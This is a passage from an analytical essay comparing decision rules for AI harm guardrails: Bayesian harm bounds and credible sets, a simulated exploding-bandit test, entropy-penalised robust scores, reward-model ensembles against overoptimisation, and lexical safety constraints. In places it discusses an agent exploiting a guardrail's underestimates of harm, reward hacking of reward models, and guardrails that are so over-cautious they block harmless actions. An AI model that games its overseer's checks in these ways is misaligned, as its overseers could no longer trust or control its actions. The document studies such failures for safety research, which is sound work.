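Cohen and Hutter's proof and the guardrail both rely on a limit on how far unlucky data can lower the true theory's posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, that posterior never falls below δ times the theory's prior. Bengio and colleagues show with an example that this limit can't be improved much in general. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and gives the first observation a 5% chance of being a 1, while a rival theory is certain of a 1. If a 1 turns up, the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.0005, and it stays there if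 the two theories make the same predictions from then on.

The limit leads to a bound on the true probability of harm, Proposition 4.3. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true P(harm) ≤ largest product ÷ (δ × prior of the true theory)

The largest product is at least the true hypothesis's product. The true hypothesis's posterior is at least δ times its prior, so dividing by δ times the prior gives the bound.

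The resulting bound is too large to be useful. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.01, the guardrail has to multiply the largest product by 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = 2000. For fast pumping, 0.0027 becomes 5.4. For slow pumping, 0.0009 becomes 1.8. Since a probability can't exceed 1, these bounds give no information about the risk of either action, and the guardrail can't use them to distinguish the two. To certify that an action has less than a 0.1 probability of harm, the guardrail would need every product to be below 0.00005. A theory with nearly all the posterior would have to put the risk below about 1 in 20,000.

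A prior of 0.01 is also high. In the 2024 essay, Bengio suggests that the prior could halve with each extra bit needed to write down a theory. A true theory only 100 bits long would then have a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and the multiplier would be around 10³¹.

### A credible set chosen by probability alone

The paper's other result for dependent data does not weight the choice of theories by harm. The guardrail ranks its theories from most to least probable and keeps those that are probable enough relative to the ones above them:

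keep the nth theory if P(τₙ) ≥ α × [P(τ₁) + P(τ₂) + … + P(τₙ)]

These theories form the α-credible set, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If α is 1, the set contains only the most probable theory. Lowering α admits more theories. The guardrail then finds the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set and rejects the action if that probability exceeds C.

According to Proposition 4.4, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true theory at every step. This is because, with at least that probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. Since the running total in the formula can't exceed 1, a posterior above α is enough for the true theory to be admitted. Proposition 4.5 follows because the highest probability of harm in a set containing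 the true theory is at least the true probability of harm.

With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.01, α has to be below 0.0005. The weaker bound divides by 0.0005, which gives 5.4. The credible set uses that number only to decide which theories to include, so the estimate of harm remains a probability. This is the main reason Bengio and colleagues prefer the set. They describe its guarantee as much stronger, and they expect it to be much safer than the product, or more useful, depending on α. Their reservation is that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Finding a theory with a large product is easier in one respect, because a program that can sample theories from the posterior conditional on harm will tend to draw those with large products. The 2024 essay proposes training a neural network to do this.

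In the aquifer example, α = 0.0004 admits H1, H2 and H3 and leaves out H4. The highest probability of harm in the set is 0.9 for fast pumping and 0.001 for slow pumping, so the guardrail rejects fast pumping and allows slow pumping. Raising H1's estimate for fast pumping to 0.004 no longer changes the result, because adding risk under one theory can't lower the maximum. Splitting H3 into three theories of 0.001 each doesn't change it either, because all three still enter the set.

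So a rule that admits theories on probability alone can handle the aquifer case correctly. Cohen and Hutter's β rule also ranks on probability alone, but it let a slight nuisance stop the agent from pumping. Here the nuisance hypothesis enters the set but doesn't affect the decision, because a slight nuisance doesn't count as a harm. The yes-or-no definition of harm serves the same purpose as the severity score in the product rule.

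A guardrail can still account for severity after the set is fixed. If the true theory is in the set, the highest expected loss under any theory in the set is at least the true expected loss. The guardrail could therefore limit that highest expected loss, or set a separate C for each class of harm, following the FAA's approach. H4 would still be excluded from the set because of its low probability.

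One drawback of the set is that any theory in it can block an action by itself. Suppose a theory with a posterior of 0.0005 puts the risk from slow pumping at 0.2. The theory adds only 0.0001 to the average probability of harm, but it is in the set and 0.2 is above C, so the guardrail rejects slow pumping.

A designer who wants the guarantee also has to choose α without knowing the true theory's prior. To be protected even if that prior is one in a billion, she needs an α below one in a billion, which also admits H4 and H5. H3 then blocks fast pumping, H4 blocks slow pumping and H5 blocks waiting. An α of 0.0004 works well for the aquifer because we know which hypotheses are made up.

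Guarding against tampering with harm reports does call for a very small α. Suppose that under one theory the data record whether harm occurred, while under another they record whether somebody reported harm. The two theories agree as long as the reporting works. If it breaks down, the data favour the second theory, because they come from the reports. Bengio and colleagues point out that the probability that both theories stay in the set for as long as the reporting works approaches 1 as α approaches 0. If the first theory counts tampering with the reports as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at it. This argument resembles the one about the operator's keyboard in Oxford, with a guardrail in place of a pessimistic agent.

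### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small simulated gambling problem. The agent chooses among ten arms, at most 25 times per episode. Each arm has ten features, each present or absent at random, and the agent can see them. A hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and individual rewards vary around that average with a variance of 1.

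Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1024 possible lists is a theory. The agent starts by assigning them equal probabilities and updates those probabilities after every reward. It picks arms at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards.

Harm occurs when a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, set at about the average reward expected from the best arm. The bandit then explodes and the episode ends. The agent therefore seeks the same high rewards that kill it. The researchers intend this as a model of cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Before each choice, the guardrail removes the arms it rejects. If it rejects all ten, the episode ends without an explosion.

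They ran 10,000 episodes with different values of C, using four guardrails:

| Guardrail | Estimate it compares with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Probability of harm under the hidden true theory | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Averaging | Probability of harm averaged over the posterior | No deaths at small C; at larger C, frequent deaths and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
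| α-credible set | Highest probability of harm in the set | With α near 0, few deaths and little reward; with α near 1, frequent deaths |
| Product | Probability of harm under the theory with the largest product | About as conservative as the credible set with α near 0 |

Even a guardrail that uses the true probability of harm allows many deaths at C = 0.1, because the limit applies to each choice separately. If every choice carried a 0.1 risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 choices would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. With a 0.01 risk, it would be about 0.22. Keeping the risk for a whole episode below 1% would require C to be about 0.0004. An AI system that makes thousands of decisions a day would need a far smaller C.

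The credible set's behaviour depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, even at larger values of C, because the set was large and the worst theory in a large set usually overstates the risk. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything. Taking more risk increased the agent's reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the agent began to die so early that its total reward fell. For intermediate values of α, the credible set performed much like averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

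The product guardrail was very cautious even though neither of its assumptions held. The agent's changing choices made the data dependent, and different lists of rewarded features could predict exactly the same rewards. The guardrail is cautious at the first step because all 1024 theories are then equally probable, so the largest product comes from the theory that gives the highest probability of harm. It therefore judges each arm by the theory that makes that arm look most harmful, as does a guardrail whose credible set contains all 1024 theories. If the guardrail then rejects every arm, the episode ends before the agent has gathered any evidence that might have shown one of them to be safe. A low death count is therefore weak evidence for either guardrail, since rejecting everything also produces no deaths.

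A second test measured how often the credible set's risk estimate was at least as high as the true risk. The agent chose arms uniformly at random, with rejections and explosions switched off. Each theory has a prior of 1/1024, so by Proposition 4.5 the estimate should meet this standard in at least a fraction 1 − 1024α of cases. This bound falls to zero when α reaches about 0.001, and it is 95% or higher only when α is about 0.00005 or less. At larger values of α, the estimates met the standard much more often than the bound guarantees.

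The good overall rate came from less dangerous arms, where an overestimate does little for safety. For arms with a true 0.5 chance of exploding, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

### What the bandit leaves out

The bandit experiment can compare ways of estimating a probability of harm. But because all explosions in the bandit are equally bad, it can't test whether a guardrail should be stricter about more serious harms, which is the main reason for having a severity score.

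In the bandit, the list of theories always contains the truth, and the agent's starting beliefs are exactly right because the researchers draw the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent assumes. Averaging over the posterior therefore gives the correct probability of harm given the agent's evidence, which is hard for any other guardrail to beat. The argument for severity weighting is more persuasive when the probabilities are unreliable, unlike in the bandit. For example, a system might give H3 a probability of 0.003 when the evidence supports 0.03.

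The experiment also has no rare catastrophic theory and no contrived one. Every theory starts at 1/1024, and all are equally likely to be true. A test of whether severity weighting keeps H3 while excluding H4 would include explosions of different sizes, a few dangerous theories with low priors that are sometimes true, others that are never true, and some episodes in which the true theory is missing from the list. With 1024 theories the program can calculate the posterior exactly, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when a neural network has to estimate it.

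### Too many theories or too few

Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems. Some simple theory may fit the dataset, however large, and still predict that harmless actions will cause harm. They ask whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it, and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as one possible remedy.

Bengio was less worried about this in his 2024 essay. He distinguishes three kinds of error a neural network could make when estimating the posterior. It could have the right theories but slightly inaccurate probabilities, which further training could fix. It could also treat an implausible theory as plausible, or miss a plausible one. Implausible theories don't worry him much, since the true theory is still on the list and the system merely rejects some actions it could have taken. Missing theories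 are more dangerous, because the system could then be confidently wrong about harm. They are also hard to detect, because a network that gives a theory almost no probability will almost never produce it when asked for examples, so checking those examples against the data won't reveal the gap.

It is reasonable to worry more about leaving out a theory than about including an implausible one when rejecting an action does little harm. It is much less reasonable when the rejected action would have prevented a disaster, or when the guardrail rejects so many actions that people turn it off.

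To make the system less likely to miss a theory, Bengio would have it read everything people have written about how the world works. A published theory would get a higher prior than a new one, because the system could describe it briefly by citing its entry in an encyclopedia of human knowledge. The data would then eliminate bad theories, including conspiracy theories. If this worked, the system would foresee any harm that a person could have predicted from a plausible published theory.

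But the data can only eliminate theories that make false predictions about what has already happened, and H4 makes none if nobody has yet pumped slowly. Publishing H4 might even raise its prior. Citing one entry out of ten million takes about 23 bits, which corresponds to a prior of roughly one in ten million, a hundred times the probability we gave H4. Someone who wanted to block slow pumping would therefore have a reason to get H4 published.

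Several other open problems are computational. A complete theory of the world is too large to search quickly, so the researchers want bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves before a risky decision. Designers also need a way to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event with a probability. Finally, a learned estimate will contain errors that the agent might exploit, because searching for high-reward actions that the guardrail will accept is, in effect, also searching for places where the guardrail underestimates harm.

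Michael Cohen, a co-author of the guardrail paper, has since co-written *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), which studies a Bayesian agent whose own calculation of expected value includes a grave possible loss. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar schemes because they could gain it little and might lead to −L. A separate mechanism transfers control to a safe mentor whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold. The paper is theoretical and does not test the 2025 guardrail.

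Suppose L = 1000 and the agent faces a single choice between a familiar option worth 0.9 and a new scheme worth 1 if it goes well. The agent tries the scheme only if it puts the probability of −L below about 0.0001, so a warning with a probability of 0.003, like H3, is more than enough to stop it. A warning with a probability of one in a billion lowers the scheme's expected value by only a millionth of a point, because the designer has capped losses at L. If the cap were 10¹² instead, the same warning would lower the expected value by 1000 points and the agent would never try anything new.

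## Penalties for improbability instead of a cutoff

Under the product rule with k = 1, H3 sets the worst case for fast pumping at −1000 if its probability is 0.0011, and has no effect if its probability is 0.0009. A graded penalty avoids this jump by allowing every hypothesis into the worst case, with a larger penalty for putting weight on less probable ones.

Picture an adversary who wants each action to look as bad as possible. The agent has its posterior, P. For each action the adversary chooses different weights, Q, over the same hypotheses, and pays for the distance between Q and P. The distance is the relative entropy:

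KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(H) × ln(Q(H) / P(H))

This is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q shifts towards hypotheses that P considers improbable. Moving all the weight onto a hypothesis with probability p gives a distance of ln(1/p), which is about 0.1 for H1, 5.8 for H3 and 20.7 for H4. The designer sets the price per unit of distance, β, in the same units as the worth of actions. The agent gives each action the lowest total the adversary can reach, and picks the action with the highest score:

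score(a) = min over Q of [Σ Q(H) × V_H(a) + β × KL(Q‖P)]

### From robust control to variational preferences

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this idea into economics in 2001, adapting it from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to keep working when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Their decision-maker has one model of the economy, suspects it is inaccurate, and wants a policy that also does tolerably well under similar models. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) describes relative entropy as measuring how far an alternative can be from the original model before the decision-maker dismisses it as implausible. Economists call the decision-maker's preferences multiplier preferences, and Tomasz Strzalecki gave them an axiomatic basis in 2011.

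A related version imposes no penalty but requires the adversary to stay within a fixed distance of P. According to *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018), the two versions are observationally equivalent, although they rank streams of consumption differently. In *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026), each fixed limit within a range of distances leads an investor to the same portfolio as some penalty weight β. But a fixed limit can also keep the investor out of the market, whereas an investor who uses the penalty always takes some position, however small.

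Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini generalised the penalty in 2006. Their variational preferences allow many cost functions besides relative entropy. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) writes the value of an action f as

value of f = min over p of [∫ u(f) dp + c(p)]

where the integral is the expected worth of f under the probabilities p, and c(p) is what the adversary pays to use them. Setting c to β times the relative entropy gives Hansen and Sargent's rule. If c is zero inside some set of probabilities and infinite outside it, the result is maximin expected utility, which Hill's agent uses once the stakes have fixed its set. A probability cutoff followed by maximin also fits the formula, with a cost of zero for any weights on the admitted hypotheses and an infinite cost for putting weight on the others. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024)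 describes the whole class as maximising a penalised worst case. On this view, a cutoff is a penalty that jumps from nothing to infinity.

### Solving for the adversary's weights

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper from June 2026, derives the adversary's best choice when the uncertain quantity is the score of a language model's answer. The same steps work for the worth of an action. The weights Q(H) must sum to one, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each Q(H) to zero:

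V_H(a) + β × [ln(Q(H) / P(H)) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for Q(H) gives

Q(H) = P(H) × exp(−V_H(a)/β) ÷ Z, with Z = Σ P(H) × exp(−V_H(a)/β)

The adversary multiplies each posterior probability by a factor that grows exponentially as the worth falls, then rescales. This is called exponential tilting. Taking logarithms, ln(Q(H)/P(H)) = −V_H(a)/β − ln Z. When we put this back into the score, the average worth cancels, leaving

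score(a) = −β ln Z = −β ln E[exp(−V(a)/β)]

where E is the average under the posterior. The score is never higher than the expected value, because the adversary can always leave the weights alone and pay nothing.

Expected value and the strict worst case are the two limits of this formula. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move any weight, so the score is the expected value. To see what happens when β is near zero, write m for the lowest worth of the action under any hypothesis:

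score(a) = m − β ln Σ P(H) × exp(−(V_H(a) − m)/β)

As β shrinks, the terms for hypotheses with a worth above m vanish. The sum approaches the posterior probability of the worst hypotheses, a fixed number, so β times its logarithm goes to zero and only m remains. This is the minimum over every hypothesis with a probability above zero, so the limit is the rule from *Be Considerate*, which has no protection against H4.

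### The aquifer at different prices

With only H1, H2 and H3 in play, the scores are:

| β | Fast pumping | Slow pumping | Adversary's weight on H3 for fast pumping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very large | 6.68 | 7.80 | 0.003 |
| 1000 | 4.49 | 7.80 | 0.008 |
| 100 | −420 | 7.80 | 0.986 |
| Near zero | −1000 | 6.00 | 1 |

At β = 100, the adversary lowers the average worth of fast pumping to about −986 but incurs a penalty of about 566, which brings the total to −420. The total for slow pumping hardly changes, because its worth varies by only 2 points across the hypotheses and the adversary gains little by moving weight between them.

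The system pumps slowly at every β in the table. The value of β matters if the slow pumps are out of order and the only alternative to fast pumping is to wait, which scores zero. The system then pumps fast if β is above about 500 and waits if it is lower. A large benefit can also count in favour of fast pumping, which was impossible under the product rule. If fast pumping were worth 500 under H1, its score at β = 1000 would rise from 4.49 to about 430. But at β = 100 it would rise only from −420 to −419, because the adversary has already moved nearly all the weight to H3.

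The score sums over hypotheses, so it avoids two earlier problems. Splitting H3 into four equal parts makes the product rule exclude it but leaves the sum unchanged. The nuisance hypothesis, which has a probability of 0.004 and gives slow pumping a worth of −1, lowers the score of slow pumping by about 0.03 and doesn't stop the system from pumping. A hypothesis may also leave some outcomes uncertain, such as whether fast pumping would do lasting damage this season. The adversary can then distort the probabilities of those outcomes as well as the weight on the hypothesis. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* shows that the penalties for these two distortions merge into one relative entropy only if they have the same coefficient.

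The penalty doesn't solve the problem of comparing value scales. Adding 2000 to the H3 row alone still makes fast pumping the better choice at β = 100, with a score of 10.0 against 8.1, as it did under maximin. Adding the same amount to every number in the table raises all the scores equally and doesn't change the choice, a property that *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) calls constant absolute ambiguity aversion. A single penalty function can't describe someone who becomes less cautious as she becomes better off, so *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024) lets the penalty vary with the action.

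Multiplying every worth by ten has the same effect on the weights as dividing β by ten, so an agent with a fixed β is more cautious about larger decisions. This reproduces the choices of Hill's governor without a set of probabilities. Suppose he accepts his advisers' figure of 10⁻⁵ for drawing a red ball and uses a β of $10 million. He values the large bet at about −$885 million and refuses it, but values the small one at about $9,989 and accepts it. However, under this formula he would refuse the large bet even if he had counted the balls and knew the figure was right. Unlike Hill's rule, which is less cautious when the evidence is good, the formula treats a well-supported probability the same as a guess.

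### The logarithmic bar

The penalty never formally excludes a possible hypothesis, but it does imply an admission bar. Suppose the ordinary hypotheses have worths that are small compared with β. Together they contribute about 1 to the sum Z. A rare hypothesis with probability p and a loss of L contributes p × exp(L/β), so it begins to dominate the sum when that exceeds 1, which means

L > β × ln(1/p)

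Beyond that point the score is roughly −L + β ln(1/p), the full loss reduced by a discount for improbability. For H3, the bar is about 5,800 at β = 1,000, so its loss of 1,000 has little effect. At β = 100 the bar is about 580, and the same loss dominates the score.

The logarithm makes this bar very low for remote possibilities:

| Probability of the hypothesis | Loss needed to dominate at β = 100 | Loss needed under the product rule, k = 1 |
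|---|---:|---:|
| 0.003 | 580 | 333 |
| One in a million | 1,380 | 10⁶ |
| One in a billion | 2,070 | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 6,910 | 10³⁰ |

The smooth rule is stricter than the product rule for H3 but far more vulnerable to invented catastrophes. Under the smooth rule, someone who makes up a threat can offset each tenfold drop in its probability by adding only 230 points of loss, whereas under the product rule they have to multiply the loss by ten.

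If H4 and H5 are included at β = 100, slow pumping and waiting both score about −10¹², so fast pumping, at −420, is the best of the three. β would have to exceed about 48 billion to stop H4 from dominating, but H3 would then have no more influence on the score than it has on the expected value.

Capping the losses helps. If no loss can exceed 1000, then at β = 100 a hypothesis needs a probability of about 0.000045 to dominate, and H4 lowers the score of slow pumping by only about 0.002. The smooth rule's safety therefore depends on the cap at least as much as on the penalty.

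### Tests on reward models

Most of the experimental evidence on such penalties comes from training language models. Developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a network that has learned from people's comparisons of answers to predict how highly they would rate a new one. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which is called overoptimisation. An ensemble is a group of reward models for the same task, often differing only in their random seeds. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to represent uncertainty about rewards, measured by the variance across members. Each member acts as a value hypothesis, usually with equal weight.

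In an early test, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree. They compared the average of the five scores, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

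When a program picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules achieved higher gold scores than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the average still overoptimised, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. Without an ensemble, the latter penalty had to be twenty times larger, and performance suffered. Ensembles of four and five members mostly performed alike, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

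Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with preference data from real people. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They then compared five-member ensembles that shared their pretraining with more diverse ones that did not. Comparisons between answers to one prompt determine only differences in score, so each reward model's scores for that prompt can shift by any constant, which makes the minimum across models meaningless. To fix the zero point, they trained the scores in each pair to sum to roughly zero.

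The table gives results for choosing the best of 64 summaries with the largest reward models. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a still larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model.

| Reward used to choose | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of five | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Minimum of five | 86.8% | 88.3% |
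| Single model (average result) | 85.3% | 85.3% |

Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum worse than the alternatives overall, though the differences between rules were generally small. With the smallest reward models, pretrained separately, the minimum scored higher on summaries, at 72.7% against 72.1%.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* suggests an explanation for the poor results: the minimum discards every score except the lowest, so it can do worse than the average when an ensemble is too small or its members are too closely correlated. This is plausible, but the experiment hardly tests it. Every ensemble had five members, so the effect of size wasn't tested. And in the table, the minimum falls further behind the average when the members are pretrained separately and so are less alike, which is the opposite of what we would expect if correlation were the problem.

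Errors that all the hypotheses share are a more serious problem for every rule, because an adversary who can only move weight between the hypotheses can't expose them. After training for helpfulness, about half of the language model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training on summaries roughly doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy led the model to leave out numbers. All five members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so taking the minimum of their scores rewarded them too.

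In a later test, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) also found small differences between the rules. The experiment had four rounds of training, each with newly collected preferences and a new reward model. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far gave no significant gain over using only the latest one, and the ways of combining them performed similarly. When the researchers enlarged the reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters, the average and the minimum gained the most. Both came close to the best method, which was to train one model on all the preference data. The ensembles had at most four members, so the results are weak evidence about large ones.

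Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much correlation costs. For J judges whose errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, the average is only as reliable as that of

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more judges can never bring the figure above 2. An error that all of them share also produces no disagreement, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' own scores cannot reveal it without some outside measure of quality.

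*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still takes the minimum over an ensemble, following Coste and colleagues. Disagreement between ensemble members is also a somewhat useful signal. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that ensembles and similar methods generally beat random selection at identifying answers whose scores a reward model predicts well, but performed inconsistently across datasets. These experiments concern answers that are somewhat better or worse than they look. None includes a rare hypothesis on which an answer does grave harm, so they are weak evidence about how any of the rules would treat H3.

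### One very low score

Replacing the posterior with a few equally weighted members causes particular trouble for rare hypotheses. The direct estimate puts the K members' scores into the formula:

−β ln [(1/K) × Σ exp(−rᵢ/β)]

where rᵢ is the score from member i. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* warns that when β is small, a single very low score can dominate this estimate. Suppose the system draws five hypotheses at random from its posterior and judges fast pumping at β = 100. The chance that H3 is among the five is about 1.5%. If it is absent, the estimate is between 7 and 10. If it appears once, it gets a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.003, and the estimate falls to about −839. The correct score of −420 is far from both.

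For small ensembles the paper recommends a simpler estimate, the average score minus 1/(2β) times the variance. This is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with a fixed coefficient. It is exact if the scores are normally distributed, but with only five members the typical error in the variance is still about 71%. The paper also sets β equal to the weight of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original version, but acknowledges that the two weights serve different purposes and need not match.

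The simpler estimate is also wrong for fast pumping even with the exact posterior, because a 0.003 chance of −1000 is nothing like a normal distribution. At β = 100 it gives −8.6 instead of −420. If the slow pumps are out of order, it ranks fast pumping above waiting at any β above about 228, although the exact formula ranks waiting higher until β reaches about 500. When β is very small, the estimate is too low instead. At β = 1 it is about −1,518, which is worse than the value of fast pumping under any of the three hypotheses.

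## Safety constraints that come before every other goal

Under a graded penalty, a large enough benefit can always justify a chance of ruining the district's aquifer. A lexical safety constraint rules out this trade-off because the district considers other goals only when choosing among actions that satisfy the constraint.

The word "lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) calls one moral requirement lexically prior to another if violating it once is worse than violating the other any number of times. For example, some people think that preventing mild headaches, however many, could never justify killing an innocent person.

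Safety can be put before other goals by recording deaths and lesser harms, such as headaches, on separate scales and comparing deaths first. Giving a death an infinite negative value doesn't work, because it makes all risks of death equally bad. Smith describes a doctor who has three medicines for a fatal disease. Each would cure it, but each might kill the patient, with a probability of 0.2 for the first, 0.01 for the second and almost zero for the third. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so under infinite values the doctor may pick any of them. With separate scales, the doctor correctly picks the third.

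### Strict priority and risk limits

These examples leave open how much risk of a catastrophe is too much. Under strict priority, any reduction in the probability of catastrophe outranks any ordinary gain. Under a risk limit, the agent bars every action whose probability of catastrophe is above a number ε, and ranks the remaining actions in the normal way:

strict priority: minimise P(catastrophe | a), and use ordinary worth only to break ties

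risk limit: maximise ordinary worth, subject to P(catastrophe | a) ≤ ε

In the aquifer example, suppose an outcome is a catastrophe if its worth under the hypothesis in question is −1000 or lower. Ordinary worth is then the expected value with those outcomes counted as zero.

| Action | Probability of catastrophe | Ordinary worth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pump fast | 0.003 (from H3) | 9.68 |
| Pump slowly | one in a billion (from H4) | 7.80 |
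| Wait | one in a billion (from H5) | 0 |

With ε = 0.001, the limit bars fast pumping and permits the other two actions, so the system pumps slowly. With ε = 0, H3 rules out fast pumping, H4 rules out slow pumping and H5 rules out waiting. This leaves no permitted action, so the designer has to supply a separate instruction.

Excluding catastrophic losses from ordinary worth matters. If the system ranked the permitted actions by full expected value, slow pumping would lose 1000 points under H4 and waiting would lose 1000 under H5. Slow pumping would still rank higher, at −992 against −1000, but anyone could reverse the order by adding a zero to the loss under H4.

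Strict priority also selects slow pumping, but only because H4 and H5 are equally improbable. If H4 had a probability of two in a billion, the system would wait, giving up 7.80 points to avoid an extra risk of one in a billion. Strict priority always permits at least one action, but when every action carries some remote risk, the choice depends on differences in probability that nobody can estimate.

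### The lexical-utility model

Strict priority has a worked-out version in the literature on the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious or irreversible damage. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed in 2021 that the principle tells people to maximise lexical utility. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the simplest form of their model. It uses two utility functions. The function u₁ is −1 if an outcome is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, while u₂ measures ordinary costs and benefits. Each has its own expected value:

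EU₁(A) = Σ P(s | A) × u₁(A, s)

EU₂(A) = Σ P(s | A) × u₂(A, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world. The agent chooses B over A if EU₁(B) is higher than EU₁(A), or if they are equal and EU₂(B) is higher than EU₂(A). Since u₁ is either −1 or 0, EU₁(A) is minus the probability of catastrophe under A. Once H3 counts as catastrophic, the −1000 in its row no longer matters, so rescaling the row can't change the result unless it changes that classification.

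The probability of catastrophe covers everything that might follow from the action in the long run. An agent that refuses every new technology doesn't automatically do well, because refusing could leave it exposed to some other disaster. In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), Daniel Steel and Bartha extended the model to several catastrophes and proved results about how to divide resources among them. If several equally bad catastrophes could occur together, the agent minimises the expected number. For a catastrophe after which nothing else makes a difference, it minimises the probability.

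The lexical-utility model satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity implies that, however bad an outcome is, an agent should accept some risk of it if the risk is small enough and the prospects are otherwise good enough. In this model, no benefit can justify even the smallest added risk of catastrophe. Smith gives the example of a short drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. The drive has a minute chance of killing someone, so if a death counts on the higher scale and staying at home is safer, the agent must stay at home and leave the headache untreated.

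Bartha and DesRoches accept the violation and defend it on practical grounds. Sometimes the available probabilities and utilities are too vague to show whether continuity holds, or to support an expected-value calculation. People may also be unwilling to trade a catastrophe against ordinary goods at any probability they actually face, whatever they would say about a chance of one in a trillion. I find this a reasonable defence of treating a 0.003 chance of ruining an aquifer as overriding, but it doesn't justify using the model to compare H4 with H5, because that comparison requires the precision the model was supposed to do without.

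Stefánsson objects that the model also turns trivial differences in harm into enormous differences in what an agent may do. In his example, a government is deciding whether to lock down during an epidemic. Its experts agree that staying open would put at most x − 1 more patients in intensive care, one short of the number that counts as a catastrophe, and the economic gain seems worth it. Then the least trusted expert predicts x. Under the model, if there is any chance that he is right, no economic gain can justify staying open.

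Making the boundary between catastrophe and non-catastrophe vague doesn't help much. Suppose each policy in a series adds one patient and a little more economic gain. If one patient never turns a non-catastrophe into a catastrophe, each policy is better than the one before it. But the last policy is clearly catastrophic and the first clearly isn't, so the first is better than the last and the preferences form a cycle. A defender of the constraint can reply that some of the comparisons have no definite answer. In that case, either both options are permissible, which allows the cycle again, or neither is, which leaves the government with no permissible choice.

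How damaging this is depends on what the model is for. A sharp break between x − 1 and x patients is hard to believe as an account of how bad things are, but it looks more ordinary as an operating rule. The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour also treats nearly identical designs differently, and engineers accept it, partly because nobody thinks the number marks a real change in value. Stefánsson himself acknowledges that someone using the lexical model might do better in practice than someone trying to calculate expected utility.

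The results also depend on which outcomes count as catastrophes. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) discuss blood services that excluded men who have sex with men, on the grounds that HIV was more common in that group. They generalise the lexical model to include ethical catastrophes, and ask whether precaution in this case is a form of discrimination. If serious discrimination counts as a catastrophe, excluding donors is no longer automatically the cautious choice.

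### Peterson's impossibility results

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule, because precise versions of it contradict other principles that a good rule should satisfy. He proved two results, which *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) restates and strengthens.

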